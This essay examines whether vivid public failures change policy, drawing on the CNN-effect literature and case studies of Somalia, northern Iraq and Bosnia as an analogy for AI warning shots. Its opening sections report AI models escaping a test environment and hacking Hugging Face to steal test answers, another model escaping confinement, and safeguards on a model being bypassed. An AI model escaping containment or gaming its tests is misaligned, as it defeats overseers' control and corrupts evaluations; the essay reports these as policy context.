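# Would vivid public AI failures change safety policy? Evidence from televised crises and AI incidents

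## Warning shots, the CNN effect and what counts as policy change

In debates about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), a warning shot is an event that reveals a much larger future danger while there is still time to act. Many people who want stricter rules for AI companies expect that a sufficiently public and frightening failure would get governments to act when years of argument have not. Do regulators act after an AI system fails publicly, and if so, how far do they go?

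On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Kahn and Forlini (2026) recalled in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some security experts had thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to put enough pressure on policymakers, a reference to the 1979 nuclear power station accident in Pennsylvania. Six days after the disclosure, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026).

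### Warning shots and focusing events

Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" in several ways. The essay *Preparing for a warning shot* defines it as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", meaning that an AI system visibly does something its makers did not intend and humanity survives. The topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses the term only for a global catastrophe that makes people worry more about later ones. An older discussion, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, counts an event only if it changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed the danger. One reply objected that COVID-19 would probably fail that test for pandemics.

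Defining a warning shot by its effect sets a high bar and, worse, is circular, as a commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* pointed out. If a warning shot is whatever convinces people, then warning shots always convince people, and nobody can ask how often a frightening failure goes unheeded. A usable definition has to depend on what the event reveals, whether or not people react. Many candidate events do go unheeded. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several from the nine months before the Hugging Face hack. In one, an attacker used two commercial AI models to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, and Washington barely reacted.

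Political scientists have an older and broader concept, the focusing event, which is a sudden, harmful and widely known event that draws attention to a policy problem. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland defined it more narrowly in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out Birkland's criteria. The event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm, or reveals possible harm, to a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at practically the same time. Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

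Focusing events and warning shots overlap but are not the same. An oil spill can be a focusing event because of the damage it has already done, whereas a warning shot may do little damage and matters because of what it implies about the next failure. The Hugging Face hack was arguably both, although the models reached only limited internal data and some credentials. "AI incident" is a much wider category than either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares the competing definitions, and the one used by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, covers any case in which an AI system caused or very nearly caused real-world harm.

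AI has not yet caused enough disasters to show whether vivid failures change safety policy. Humanitarian crises provide more evidence, and scholars have spent three decades studying whether pictures of famine and massacre made governments intervene. The comparison is useful because the harm is vivid, the coverage is heavy, and distant governments can choose to do nothing. But it is imperfect because military intervention puts a country's own soldiers at risk, whereas AI regulation imposes costs on companies that can lobby against it, and the victims of an AI failure may be voters. Some of these differences could make governments more likely to respond to an AI failure than to a humanitarian crisis, and others could make them less likely to.

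### Where the CNN effect came from

The CNN effect is the claimed power of news coverage, especially live television, to change how governments respond to a crisis. It is named after Cable News Network, the American 24-hour news channel. *The CNN effect* (Robinson, 1999) traces the idea to two developments. During the 1980s, new technology let broadcasters show distant events as they happened, such as the protests in Tiananmen Square and the fall of the Berlin Wall. Then the Cold War ended, and with it the anti-communist consensus that, on this account, had kept journalists and policymakers on the same side.

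Two interventions seemed to confirm the idea. Western governments created safe havens for Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq in 1991, and the United States sent troops to Somalia in 1992, both after distressing pictures appeared on Western television. The diplomat George Kennan complained that coverage of Somalia had displaced the normal channels of policymaking. Humanitarian writers welcomed this influence and hoped to use it. Robinson was struck that both critics and supporters rarely questioned whether the influence existed.

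Part of the confusion was over what the term meant. Livingston (1997), in *Clarifying the CNN Effect*, argued that writers kept slipping between three different claims, and he separated them:

- Agenda setting: coverage lifts an issue from mid-level officials to the top of government. James Baker, a former secretary of state, said that television had made the Balkan war a crisis the Clinton administration had to do something about, while Rwanda, which was at least as bad, got no such response.
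- Acceleration: coverage shortens the time for a decision. Richard Haass, who worked in the White House during the 1991 Gulf War, recalled having perhaps half an hour to answer a statement by Saddam Hussein before the evening news.
- Impediment: coverage gets in the way of an operation, either by turning the public against it or by giving away secrets. In October 1993 pictures of a dead American soldier in the streets of Mogadishu hastened the US withdrawal from Somalia.

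These effects can follow one another in a single crisis. People who hope that AI warning shots will change policy are mostly hoping for agenda setting, the effect for which Livingston found the weakest evidence. It is more plausible that coverage speeds up decisions, though quick decisions may be poor ones.

### The rival view

Other researchers argue that influence runs the other way, with news media mostly building support for what powerful people already want. This view is called "manufacturing consent", after a book by Noam Chomsky and Edward Herman. Robinson (2001), in *Theorizing the Influence of Media on World Politics*, distinguishes two versions. In the executive version, coverage follows the government's line. A standard example is Robert Entman's study of two airliners, which found that US media treated the Soviet downing of a Korean passenger jet in the 1980s as a moral outrage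 but the US downing of an Iranian one as a technical failure.

The elite version allows for more dissent. Lance Bennett called its central mechanism indexing, meaning that news media tend to keep criticism within the range of disagreement among officials. Daniel Hallin had found this pattern in coverage of the Vietnam War, where critical reporting appeared only after part of the Washington establishment had turned against the war. Indexing implies that after a frightening AI failure, news media will sustain criticism of government inaction only where some officials or legislators are already making that criticism.

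Robinson accepts most of the evidence for indexing, the idea that journalists take their views from officials, but disputes the conclusion that their reports have no effect. When officials disagree, reporters may adopt one faction's account of the problem, and that faction may win because of the coverage.

### Robinson's policy-media interaction model

His paper *The Policy-Media Interaction Model* (2000) proposes that coverage changes policy when policy is uncertain and the coverage both criticises the government and empathises with the people who are suffering.

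Policy uncertainty means that the executive has no policy on the issue or is divided over it. Robinson later added ambiguous policies, and described certainty as the degree of agreement and coordination within the executive. The other condition is critical and empathetic framing. Framing is how a report selects and arranges facts so that the audience understands an event in a particular way. Critical and empathetic framing sides with the victims and faults the government, openly or by implication, for not acting. The coverage also has to be extensive, with front-page stories and leading television items over several days.

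Under the model, coverage should matter for three reasons when both conditions hold. Officials who already want a change gain bargaining power over their colleagues. Where no policy exists, ministers fear a public relations disaster and may improvise a policy to stop the criticism. A government without an agreed position also has nothing convincing to tell reporters, which leaves it more exposed to the next day's stories.

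When policy is certain, the model predicts that the government will keep it even under hostile coverage and use its press operation to promote it. When elites agree as well, coverage should mostly support the official line, as the manufacturing-consent school expects. When policy is uncertain but coverage lacks critical framing, the media should not put pressure on the government either, because reports that present a war as ancient hatreds among equally guilty sides give viewers little reason to demand action.

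Robinson (2000), in *The News Media and Intervention*, measures all this over the period leading up to a decision. He counts articles per day in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, notes which reached the front page, and checks the running order or airtime on CBS evening news. For framing, he looks at the words journalists chose, such as descriptions of Western policy as "doing too little too late". He judges certainty by whether the executive was keeping to a settled policy or still arguing over what to do. He then compares the result with other accounts of how officials reached the decision, including memoirs.

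The media counts are fairly objective. The judgement about certainty is less so, since a researcher who knows that a policy changed can easily find signs that it had been uncertain. The two conditions are also hard to separate. If indexing is right, a split among officials produces critical coverage, and the same split makes a change of policy more likely with or without the coverage. A case could therefore fit the model perfectly even if the news made no difference.

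### Why correlation misleads

News coverage and intervention can occur together without the coverage causing the intervention. A famine that kills hundreds of thousands of people will draw both reporters and relief planes, even if no official watches the news. Policy can also lead to coverage. Officials who want action brief reporters to win over their colleagues, and reporters follow troops once a government has sent them. In Somalia in 1992, most of the coverage came after the decision it supposedly caused.

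Crises of similar severity can receive very different amounts of news coverage. Livingston counted mentions of thirteen major humanitarian emergencies in five American news organisations from January 1995 to mid-May 1996. Sudan and Bosnia each had roughly four million people at risk, but Bosnia received 46% of the mentions in the *New York Times* and 67% of those on CNN, while Sudan received about 3% and 1%. He concluded that coverage typically followed official action and the presence of US troops. So when heavy coverage and intervention occur together, a government's prior interest in the place may explain both.

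*The Influence of News Coverage on Humanitarian Aid* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2021) draws on interviews with 30 senior officials who work on aid policy for 16 governments. According to Nieman Lab's account of the study, some officials said that sudden, intense coverage had increased aid whether or not the crisis merited it. After the Beirut explosion of 2020, one government made an early decision to help Lebanon, a middle-income country that its limited budget would not normally have covered. This is good evidence that coverage can increase aid, but it relies on officials' own accounts of their motives, and emergency aid is a smaller commitment than sending an army. A better test would use something that changes the coverage but affects the decision in no other way, which economists call an instrumental variable.

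Companies can also steer reporters when an AI fails, because they often hold the facts. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach pushed regulators towards the wrong fixes. Digital Spirits suspects that the story drew wide attention partly because the AI companies stressed that it mattered. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had reported in April that one of its own models had escaped confinement and posted on public web pages, but it did so deep inside a 244-page technical document. The amount of coverage an AI failure gets may therefore depend as much on how a company chose to announce it as on how dangerous it was.

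### Five levels of response

Whether a government acted is too coarse a measure for any of this evidence. In interviews with officials in the early 1990s, the journalist Nik Gowing found that coverage rarely changed strategy, more often changed tactics, and most often produced cosmetic gestures, such as flying a small number of injured children out of a war zone. Governments made some of these gestures to deflect pressure for larger action. Robinson's later overview for E-International Relations, *Media as a Driving Force in International Politics*, concludes that media influence appears to grow as the political risk and cost of the response fall, which is consistent with Gowing's findings. It therefore helps to distinguish five outcomes.

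1. Statements. After the Hugging Face hack Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called it "extremely alarming" and demanded mandatory independent safety testing, as Kahn and Forlini reported.
2. Bills and inquiries. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported a new bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, it would make leading AI companies build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", at which, wrote Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, senators split over whether slowing AI down would hand China the lead.
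3. Action under existing powers. In June 2026 the US government temporarily imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way round the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to disable both for everyone, and the government lifted the controls two weeks later.
4. A narrow new law, which creates a binding duty or prohibition for one kind of harm. The AI Incident Reporting Act would belong here if Congress passed it. CNAS describes it as a duty on companies to disclose significant AI risks and incidents.
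5. A costly general restriction, such as a requirement that every advanced model obtain a government licence before release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 shows where the line ran: it invited companies to give the government early access to their models, and stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing.

A bill stays at the second level, however drastic its contents, until a legislature passes it. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the incident-reporting bill on 25 June, almost four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so the hack cannot explain why the bill exists, though it might help the bill pass during a policy window, a short period in which change becomes possible. The levels are only roughly ordered by force. For two weeks in June, the use of an existing power affected two AI models more than many narrow statutes would. A new law may also change very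 little. DeLeo and colleagues note that much legislation after disasters simply sends more money to existing programmes, without any close look at whether they had worked.

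## Somalia 1992: coverage that followed the decision

Civil war and drought had produced a famine in Somalia, and in December 1992 President George H. W. Bush sent 28,000 American troops to protect food deliveries. The usual account is that television pictures of starving children made viewers want something done, and that Bush responded. The United States had no pressing security interest in the country, so the pictures seemed to be the only possible explanation.

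George Kennan wrote the best-known version of this argument in his diary as the troops set off, and the *New York Times* printed it the following September. In the passage quoted in Sharkey's *When Pictures Drive Foreign Policy*, Kennan wrote that Congress and the public had accepted the deployment mainly because of media coverage, above all on television. He added that if "popular emotional impulses" stirred up by commercial television were going to decide where the armed forces went, the government's deliberative bodies had no place left. Dan Rather, the CBS News anchor, replied in a letter to the paper that this view flattered people in his trade but was wrong.

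The claim that coverage drove Bush's decision to intervene needs different evidence from the claim that it explains why nobody stopped him. Coverage that came after he had decided could support only the second claim. The first is the one that matters to people who hope an AI failure will move a reluctant government, and testing it is largely a matter of checking whether the coverage came before the decision.

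### Before and after 25 November

Bush chose a large American-led deployment at a White House meeting on 25 November 1992. Robinson picked Somalia because it looked like an easy case for the view that coverage causes intervention. He did his usual count of coverage in two newspapers and on the CBS evening news for the weeks before and after that date.

In the run-up to the decision, the two newspapers together averaged 0.8 articles a day on Somalia, and the story reached the front page only twice. CBS covered it for 3 minutes 30 seconds in three weeks, or about ten seconds a day. Between 25 November and 9 December, when the first marines landed, the newspapers averaged 9 articles a day and CBS broadcast 131 minutes 40 seconds of coverage, or nearly nine minutes a day.

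The low coverage figures from before the decision are the main evidence here. Coverage would have jumped afterward even if earlier reports had pushed Bush into acting, because any deployment on this scale attracts cameras. But the claim that coverage controlled the decision requires heavy pressure beforehand, and ten seconds a day is too little for that.

This evidence supports Kennan's claim about consent fairly well. Robinson (2001), in *Operation Restore Hope and the Illusion of a News Media Driven Intervention*, found that journalists framed the later coverage in a way that built support for the deployment. They sympathised with the Somalis and emphasised the good the troops might do more than the possible pitfalls. According to Graybill (2004), in *CNN Made Me Do (Not Do) It*, former State Department spokesman Richard Boucher recalled that officials had not needed to spend as much time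 arguing for intervention. Kennan was also writing during this surge of coverage. Anyone looking back from December would have remembered weeks of pictures from Somalia, and could easily have forgotten that most of them came after the decision.

### The August airlift

But the November decision followed an earlier one, in August, when Bush ordered a military airlift of food. If television caused the airlift, it also contributed to the November decision.

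Livingston and Todd Eachus (1995) plotted the daily number of Somalia stories on the broadcast networks and CNN, along with CNN's minutes of coverage, from July to December 1992, and marked official decisions on the same timeline. Network coverage jumped fivefold almost overnight after the White House announced the airlift on 14 August, and it grew again when the administration announced that it would send troops. CNN had covered Somalia only sporadically before the airlift. American aid also began before the increase in coverage, with the US Agency for International Development shipping about 12,000 tons of food to Somalia in 1991.

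A surge after the announcement leaves room for a smaller influence before it. Jonathan Mermin (1997) looked for one by identifying the full-length Somalia stories on ABC, CBS and NBC and setting them against what politicians were doing in Washington. Only three such stories ran in the weeks before the airlift. Graybill gives the sequence, which also draws on Livingston and Eachus:

- 22 July: Senator Nancy Kassebaum, a Republican just back from a fact-finding trip, tells a House committee that she supports sending a UN security force. ABC runs a story the same day.
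- 27 July: the White House spokesman says that Somalia requires the world's urgent attention.
- 31 July: CBS runs a story.
- 3 and 10 August: resolutions on Somalia in the Senate and then the House.
- 12 August: Bush authorises the airlift in a meeting with his advisers.
- 13 August: ABC runs its second story.
- 14 August: the White House announces the airlift.

The ABC story of 13 August, otherwise the best candidate for a media effect, aired the day after Bush made the decision. The July stories came before the decision, but politicians had put Somalia on the agenda before the networks covered it. Kassebaum was openly contradicting the administration, which did not want a UN force in Somalia until the fighting stopped, so reporters had a conflict within the president's own party to cover as well as a famine. According to CNAS's *Working Case Study* (2020), an American embassy official in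 Kenya called her visit and testimony a turning point in US policy.

Television had shown the famine earlier in the year, with little prompting from politicians. ABC's *Nightline* devoted a programme to Somalia in January, the networks ran three full stories between January and early March with grim forecasts of how many would starve, and CNN broadcast eight reports in two weeks in May. Graybill found no evidence that the *Nightline* programme changed senior officials' policy, and Mermin judged the network stories too early to have contributed much to the airlift. CNN's reports may have influenced Kassebaum and her Democratic counterpart Paul Simon, but nobody has shown that they did. This early coverage is the closest Somalia comes to a test of whether pictures alone change policy, and for months no change was visible.

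The message known to have reached Bush that summer was a written cable, sent in early July by Smith Hempstone, the US ambassador to Kenya. It described the famine, and Bush wrote in its margin, "This is very, very upsetting. I want more information." Hempstone did not favour intervention and warned Washington against getting stuck in a quagmire.

In November, politicians again prompted the coverage. The three networks together gave Somalia 250 seconds of coverage between mid-September and 8 November, while the presidential election took up the news. On 9 November Kassebaum, Simon and a third senator held a press conference calling for further action, and on 18 November members of a congressional delegation held another after visiting Somalia. The networks ran four full stories between 9 and 24 November. Coverage therefore recovered somewhat just before Bush's decision. Robinson's tally could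 easily understate this recovery because it left out ABC and NBC.

Mermin concluded that if television helped make Somalia an issue, it did so with "powerful, outspoken allies in Washington". Indexing would predict this, but the coverage could still have mattered, because Kassebaum sought out the cameras and presumably thought they would help. Lawrence Eagleburger, acting secretary of state by November, remembered intense pressure from a few members of Congress and named her in particular. Nobody can now separate the effect of her private lobbying from that of her television appearances.

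### What a count of stories can miss

Some of the people closest to the decision gave television more credit than these researchers do. Eagleburger said that television had "a great deal to do" with Bush's decision, according to *The Western Media and Africa*. Bush recalled in 1999 that after he and his wife saw starving children on television around mid-November 1992, he told his defence secretary and his top general to do something. *The Effort to Save Somalia* (Poole, 2005), an official history based on interviews and the files of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, states that "Press images of a massive famine provoked US intervention in Somalia."

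There is a sound argument behind this. Minutes of coverage are a reasonable measure of pressure on the public, but one report can move a president, and full stories did run at about the time Bush remembered seeing one. Three weeks is also a short window. The networks spent 55 minutes on the airlift between mid-August and mid-September, and Bush may have been moved by those pictures but waited until after the election to act. The earlier counts cover only television, so they cannot rule out an influence from newspaper photographs in July.

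Most of the late-summer coverage was itself a response to the airlift Bush had announced. This weakens the argument from delay, because it leaves only a handful of earlier reports as a possible original cause. Officials also kept working on Somalia through weeks when the networks hardly mentioned it. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library lists meetings on Somalia by the Deputies Committee, a group of second-ranking national security officials, on 4 and 28 September, 21 October and 20 November.

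Poole's own narrative also includes reasons for acting in November that have little to do with television. The military airlift was due to end in January. Armed gangs were stealing so much food that, by a UN envoy's estimate, perhaps only a fifth reached the people who needed it. Five hundred Pakistani peacekeepers held Mogadishu airport but could do little beyond it, and on 13 November they came under heavy fire. American intelligence analysts thought the UN's plan for about 3,500 troops was hopelessly small. At the meeting on 25 November, Bush had three options: continue the current effort, support a larger UN force with American logistics, or send an American-led force of at least a division. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reluctantly recommended the third because he thought nothing smaller would work.

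The officials' testimony is also weaker evidence than it seems. CNAS points out that Bush and Eagleburger also credited pressure from Congress. In his televised speech of 4 December, reproduced in Salem Press' *Bush Addresses the Nation on Somalia*, Bush said that every American had seen the shocking images. That was close to true by then, but only after nine days of heavy coverage of a decision he had already made. A president also has an obvious reason to prefer a story about pity for starving children to one about a failing UN mission.

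Officials can react to coverage they expect, and a count of past broadcasts would miss that influence. A Joint Staff paper written the day before the decision used expected coverage as an argument for staying out, warning that "killing teenage bandits to save starving children will not sell well on CNN".

The reply supports a modest version of the CNN effect. Pictures probably helped to keep Somalia on Bush's mind. They also gave officials confidence that the public would support what they expected to be a limited, low-risk operation, which is roughly the view in the reference work American Foreign Relations. But too little coverage came before the decision to have forced it.

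### October 1993 and the withdrawal

Somalia is also the standard example of pictures forcing a government out of a war, and here the timing fits much better. By the summer of 1993 the mission had shifted from guarding food to hunting Mohammed Farah Aideed, a warlord whose militia had killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers in June. On 3 October an American raid on a meeting of his officers turned into a long firefight in which 18 US soldiers died. Over the next two days television and newspapers showed a crowd dragging a dead American through Mogadishu. They also showed the battered face of a captured pilot.

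Sharkey reported that thousands of people called Congress to demand a withdrawal, and that members cited the pictures and the calls in angry speeches. The national security adviser, Anthony Lake, said that the photographs had made President Clinton "very angry" and had given "a new urgency" to the White House's efforts to clarify its policy. On 7 October Clinton announced that all American troops would leave by 31 March 1994. *American Foreign Relations* describes television's effect on this decision as more decisive than its effect on Bush's.

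The pictures and the deaths arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. No American reporters were left in Mogadishu. A Somali who used to work for Reuters as a driver and assistant filmed the soldier's body with a camera the agency had given him after pulling out its own staff. If he had missed the scene, 18 soldiers would still have died in a mission that Clinton had never properly explained to Congress or the public.

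The administration was also already looking for a way out. In September, according to Poole, Defense Secretary Les Aspin talked of an exit strategy and the Deputies Committee considered coming to terms with Aideed. On 30 September, his last day in office, Powell told Clinton that the situation was unravelling and that all US and UN troops should leave. Outside the government, the Heritage Foundation had published *Time to Pull Out of Somalia* on 27 September, a week before the pictures appeared. The journalist Warren Strobel, whose research Graybill draws on, concluded that Clinton was moving towards withdrawal before the firefight, mainly because of pressure from Congress. In Strobel's view, public support fell because the mission's cost and length had exceeded what people had been led to expect, and the pictures "fell into this gap".

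Even so, the pictures may well have mattered. Earlier bloodshed had pushed policy toward escalation. After the June killings, the UN authorised the arrest of those responsible. After ambushes of American troops in August, Powell dropped his opposition to sending special forces, and Aspin sent a task force of 440. Clinton's advisers also considered massive retaliation in October. The high October death toll explains some of the difference, but the film of the body probably also contributed to a reversal that took four days. Its most likely effect was what Livingston called acceleration, in which an exit that officials were already discussing became a public commitment with a date.

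Madeleine Albright, then the US ambassador to the UN, told a Senate committee that month that television increased the pressure both to enter crises and to leave them when things went wrong. Somalia supports the second claim better than the first. One case cannot establish a general rule, but there are reasons to expect television to have more effect on decisions to leave. Officials and legislators already favoured leaving, it reduced the danger to Americans, and the president could commit to it in a single announcement. Going in had required a military plan, a UN resolution, contributions from other countries and months of argument.

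Safety policy includes both kinds of decision. Suspending an AI product after a visible failure is more like the withdrawal, because it stops something already running. A licensing system for advanced models would be more like the deployment, because someone has to design it, pay for it and defend it long after the coverage ends.

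## Northern Iraq 1991 and Bosnia 1994–95: where coverage probably mattered

In northern Iraq in 1991, and twice in Bosnia, heavy coverage came before Western governments took steps they had been avoiding, whereas in Somalia most of the coverage came after the decision. The order of events therefore doesn't rule out a CNN effect in northern Iraq or Bosnia, but it is harder to tell whether governments would have done the same without the coverage.

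### The Kurdish safe havens

The American-led coalition stopped fighting Iraq on 28 February 1991. Shi'ites in the south and Kurds in the north then rose against Saddam Hussein, whom Western leaders had publicly said they wanted gone. His army crushed both revolts, and huge numbers of Kurds fled into the freezing mountains along the Turkish border. President Bush and John Major, the British prime minister, at first treated the crisis as Iraq's internal affair. Within weeks they reversed their position, and Western troops and aircraft were guarding "safe havens" for the Kurds inside Iraq.

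The fullest case for media influence comes from the sociologist Martin Shaw, whose 1996 study examined Britain's two main television news services in March and April 1991. His later summary, *Crystallizations of media in the global revolution* (Shaw, 2000), rejected the idea that pictures had this influence on their own. Reporters on the mountainsides explained what viewers were seeing, and presenters in London repeated the same story for weeks. The story connected the refugees' suffering to Western leaders who had called for Saddam's removal and then ignored the people who tried it. In a passage from the 1996 book that Robinson quotes, Shaw wrote that the coverage set the victims' faith in those leaders against their "diplomatic evasions" until the leaders could no longer ignore it. He thought this amounted to a campaign. The tabloids joined in during the final weeks before Major, and then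 Bush, changed course.

Gowing (1994), in *Real Time Television Coverage of Armed Conflicts and Diplomatic Crises*, gives a similar account of events inside the British government. His account carries some weight because his more than one hundred interviews mostly led him to the opposite view, that ministers resist television. By his account, the pictures moved Major "as he was putting on his socks in his flat" one Sunday morning. Major defied his diplomats' advice, worked out the plan on a flight to a European summit in Luxembourg, and within days had won over his European partners and then Bush.

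The rival explanation is that the intervention served Turkey's interests. Turkey was a NATO ally with a Kurdish conflict of its own, and it did not want the refugees, so havens on the Iraqi side of the border suited it well. Robinson cites the philosopher Howard Adelman, who argued in 1992 that worry about refugees crossing borders was the main motive for interventions of this kind. Robinson also faults Shaw for analysing the news bulletins closely but saying little about how policymakers saw the situation. Turkey may even have helped bring about the coverage. It normally kept journalists out of the region, but this time it let in camera crews with satellite dishes, and it had good reason to let the world see the refugees because it wanted help with them.

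Shaw replied that he had never claimed coverage was the only cause. He noted that the British reversal came as the media campaign peaked, and that ministers justified it in humanitarian terms that responded to the television coverage. Both points are also consistent with Britain acting for Turkey's sake, since the refugee problem was growing along with the criticism and a government with that motive would also have talked about suffering. Better evidence for Shaw is that Major moved before Bush and against official advice. If strategic concern for Turkey had driven the plan, one would expect diplomats to have pushed for it. Turkey's interest explains quite well why Bush agreed and why the havens were in Iraq, but it explains less well why the proposal came from London and why it came that week.

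Television may help explain why northern Iraq got a safe haven and the Shi'ite south did not, but the north also had a willing neighbour in Turkey. Cameras could not reach the south, so British television had almost no film of the Shi'ite revolt, although Shaw found that it reported the revolt more consistently than any newspapers except the liberal broadsheets. Officials told Gowing that practical obstacles mattered more than the lack of pictures, since the Gulf states would not host the sort of operation that Turkey supported.

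Coverage probably determined when Britain acted, and may have determined whether it proposed safe havens at all. Even Shaw regarded the case as almost unique. News organisations already had people and equipment in the region, journalists resented how tightly the armed forces had controlled them during the war, and they could directly link Western leaders' words to the victims. That link may be the most useful detail for AI. A similar one would exist after an AI failure if a government had vouched for the system or rejected a specific safeguard, but many failures would have no such history.

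### The market in Sarajevo

On 5 February 1994 a mortar shell killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market. Camera crews lived less than a mile away, so viewers abroad saw the bodies the same day. Four days later President Clinton backed a NATO ultimatum requiring the Bosnian Serbs besieging the city to withdraw their heavy weapons or face air strikes.

American policy on Bosnia was weak enough for television coverage to matter. The last serious peace plan had collapsed in the spring of 1993, leaving what *The Bosnian War Cables* (Foreign Policy, 2015) describes as a policy vacuum. Secretary of State Warren Christopher called Bosnia the "issue from hell" (Barthe and David, *Foreign Policy-Making in the Clinton Administration*, 2016).

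But the policy had started to change before the shell landed. Strobel (1996), in *The CNN Effect*, drew on nearly a hundred interviews with officials, military officers and journalists. He learned that Christopher had presented his colleagues with a plan for more aggressive action only days earlier, partly because the quarrel with Europe over Bosnia was damaging NATO. One State Department official was in a meeting about the new policy when the news arrived, and worried that everyone would mistake the policy for a reaction to the massacre. Gowing found similar pressure for action in Europe. France had been pressing for it since December, and its foreign minister had told Christopher that the Europeans would take a tougher line alone if the United States did not engage. The British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, had taken a similar message to Washington the week before. NATO also had an operational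 plan from a crisis the previous summer, and its aircraft were already in Italy.

Strobel concluded that without the pictures, an internal debate that took a few days might have lasted months. "It was a short window. We took advantage of it," recalled Dee Dee Myers, then the White House spokeswoman. Christopher said that television images had moved forward a policy the administration had clearly started on. Livingston's term for this is acceleration, and it is the interpretation that best fits the interviews.

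It may still understate the pictures' effect. Without them, the debate might have lasted months and still ended in nothing, as earlier debates about Bosnia had. Graham Allison, an assistant secretary of defense at the time, told Gowing that he did not think American policy would have changed if the same shell had killed the same number of people with no pictures. Sir Robin Renwick, the British ambassador in Washington, put more weight on the massacre itself and said it would not have triggered action "if people were not already thinking about action". Both men could be right, because the pictures may have been necessary even though they would have had little effect if the government had not already been considering a change.

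The British response shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the pictures. Hurd and one official had seen no film when they condemned the attack. They relied on radio and news agency reports, and the known death toll was then thirty. But the official knew what the film would look like, and told Gowing that the response would probably have been slower and weaker if the shell had landed somewhere cameras could not easily reach. When European foreign ministers met two days later, the film helped persuade them that another routine statement would not be enough.

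For comparison, Gowing cites the Serb shelling of Srebrenica, a besieged Muslim town in eastern Bosnia, which killed 56 people and injured 90 in April 1993. No camera recorded it and, he writes, no dramatic international response followed. This is about the closest match Bosnia provides, but it is still a loose one. NATO did not yet have a plan for air strikes around a besieged city, and France was not yet pressing Washington. The UN Security Council also did respond to the situation in Srebrenica that month, partly because of other footage from the town.

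Public opinion seems to have had little influence on the ultimatum. A Gallup poll after the massacre found 48% of Americans in favour of air strikes and 43% against, with conditions attached. Marlin Fitzwater, who had been President Bush's press secretary, saw "no avalanche of letters to Congress". By Gowing's account, American television had almost stopped covering Bosnia within three days and turned to a figure-skating scandal and a snowstorm, so the ultimatum came after the coverage had faded. The pictures more plausibly had their influence inside governments. "Those who wanted to do something seized on it," Allison said, and the French used the massacre to press the Americans by telephone. Robinson's model includes this mechanism, in which coverage strengthens officials who already want a change.

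Governments also acted before they knew who had fired the shell. They blamed the Serbs at once, but UN investigators who examined the crater would not say who was responsible. A UN war crimes tribunal later attributed the shell to Bosnian Serb forces. An ultimatum at least left some time for doubts to surface before any bombing.

### Gorazde, July 1995

The footage from Srebrenica in 1993 had consequences two years later. Tony Birtley, a freelance television journalist, had talked his way onto a Bosnian army helicopter and filmed the hunger and squalor inside the town. Venezuela's ambassador to the UN, Diego Arria, led a group of smaller states on the Security Council that used his pictures to demand protection for its inhabitants. These states had few diplomats or spies in Bosnia and depended on television for information. On 16 April 1993 they got a resolution making Srebrenica a "safe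 area", despite objections from the major powers and warnings from UN officers that nobody could defend it. Sir David Hannay, the British ambassador, told Gowing that the pictures had "tipped the resistance". The Council soon made other towns safe areas, including Gorazde. A year later, only about 150 Canadian soldiers were protecting Srebrenica. Arria said afterwards that he had not known they were creating "a trap".

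The Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica on 11 July 1995. On 23 July the United States threatened air strikes to stop Gorazde from being captured too. Robinson chose this decision as a hard test of media influence because it could already be explained well without the media, as an attempt to prevent the collapse of the whole UN mission in Bosnia.

Robinson first measured coverage in the twelve days between the two events. From 11 to 18 July the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* averaged 8 articles a day, ten times their rate before Bush's decision on Somalia. CBS led its evening news with the fall of Srebrenica from 11 to 14 July. He found that journalists sympathised with the refugees and blamed Western governments for failing to protect the town, describing Western policy as "sickly" and as "one humiliation after another". He also found that officials were still debating whether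 to answer another attack on a safe area with force. Both of the model's conditions therefore held before the decision, so the model predicted that coverage would influence the decision. Robinson checked this against accounts of the decision by Susan Woodward and the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke, which also mentioned the effect of the coverage. He concluded that coverage was likely to have been a key factor.

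Fear of a UN collapse is still a serious rival explanation. Officials knew how bad things were without CBS. An American diplomat reporting from Sarajevo recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) cabling Washington on 10 July about the panic among Bosnian leaders. His cable the next day had "Srebrenica Doomed" in its subject line. He wrote that the nightmare was that the Serb commander Ratko Mladić would wipe out the enclaves and then turn on Sarajevo. A collapse might also have forced Clinton to send American soldiers to rescue the peacekeepers, which he very much wanted to avoid. These were sufficient reasons to defend Gorazde even without the coverage.

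In Robinson's favour, the two explanations overlap. The mission was under threat partly because the world had seen it fail and newspapers were calling the failure a humiliation every day. Shaw adds that officials expected Bosnia to bring them bad coverage during the 1996 presidential campaign, and he thinks this pushed them towards a peace settlement. Coverage therefore plausibly made the UN's weakness harder to tolerate, but its effect is close to impossible to measure because the coverage and the military disaster arrived on the same day.

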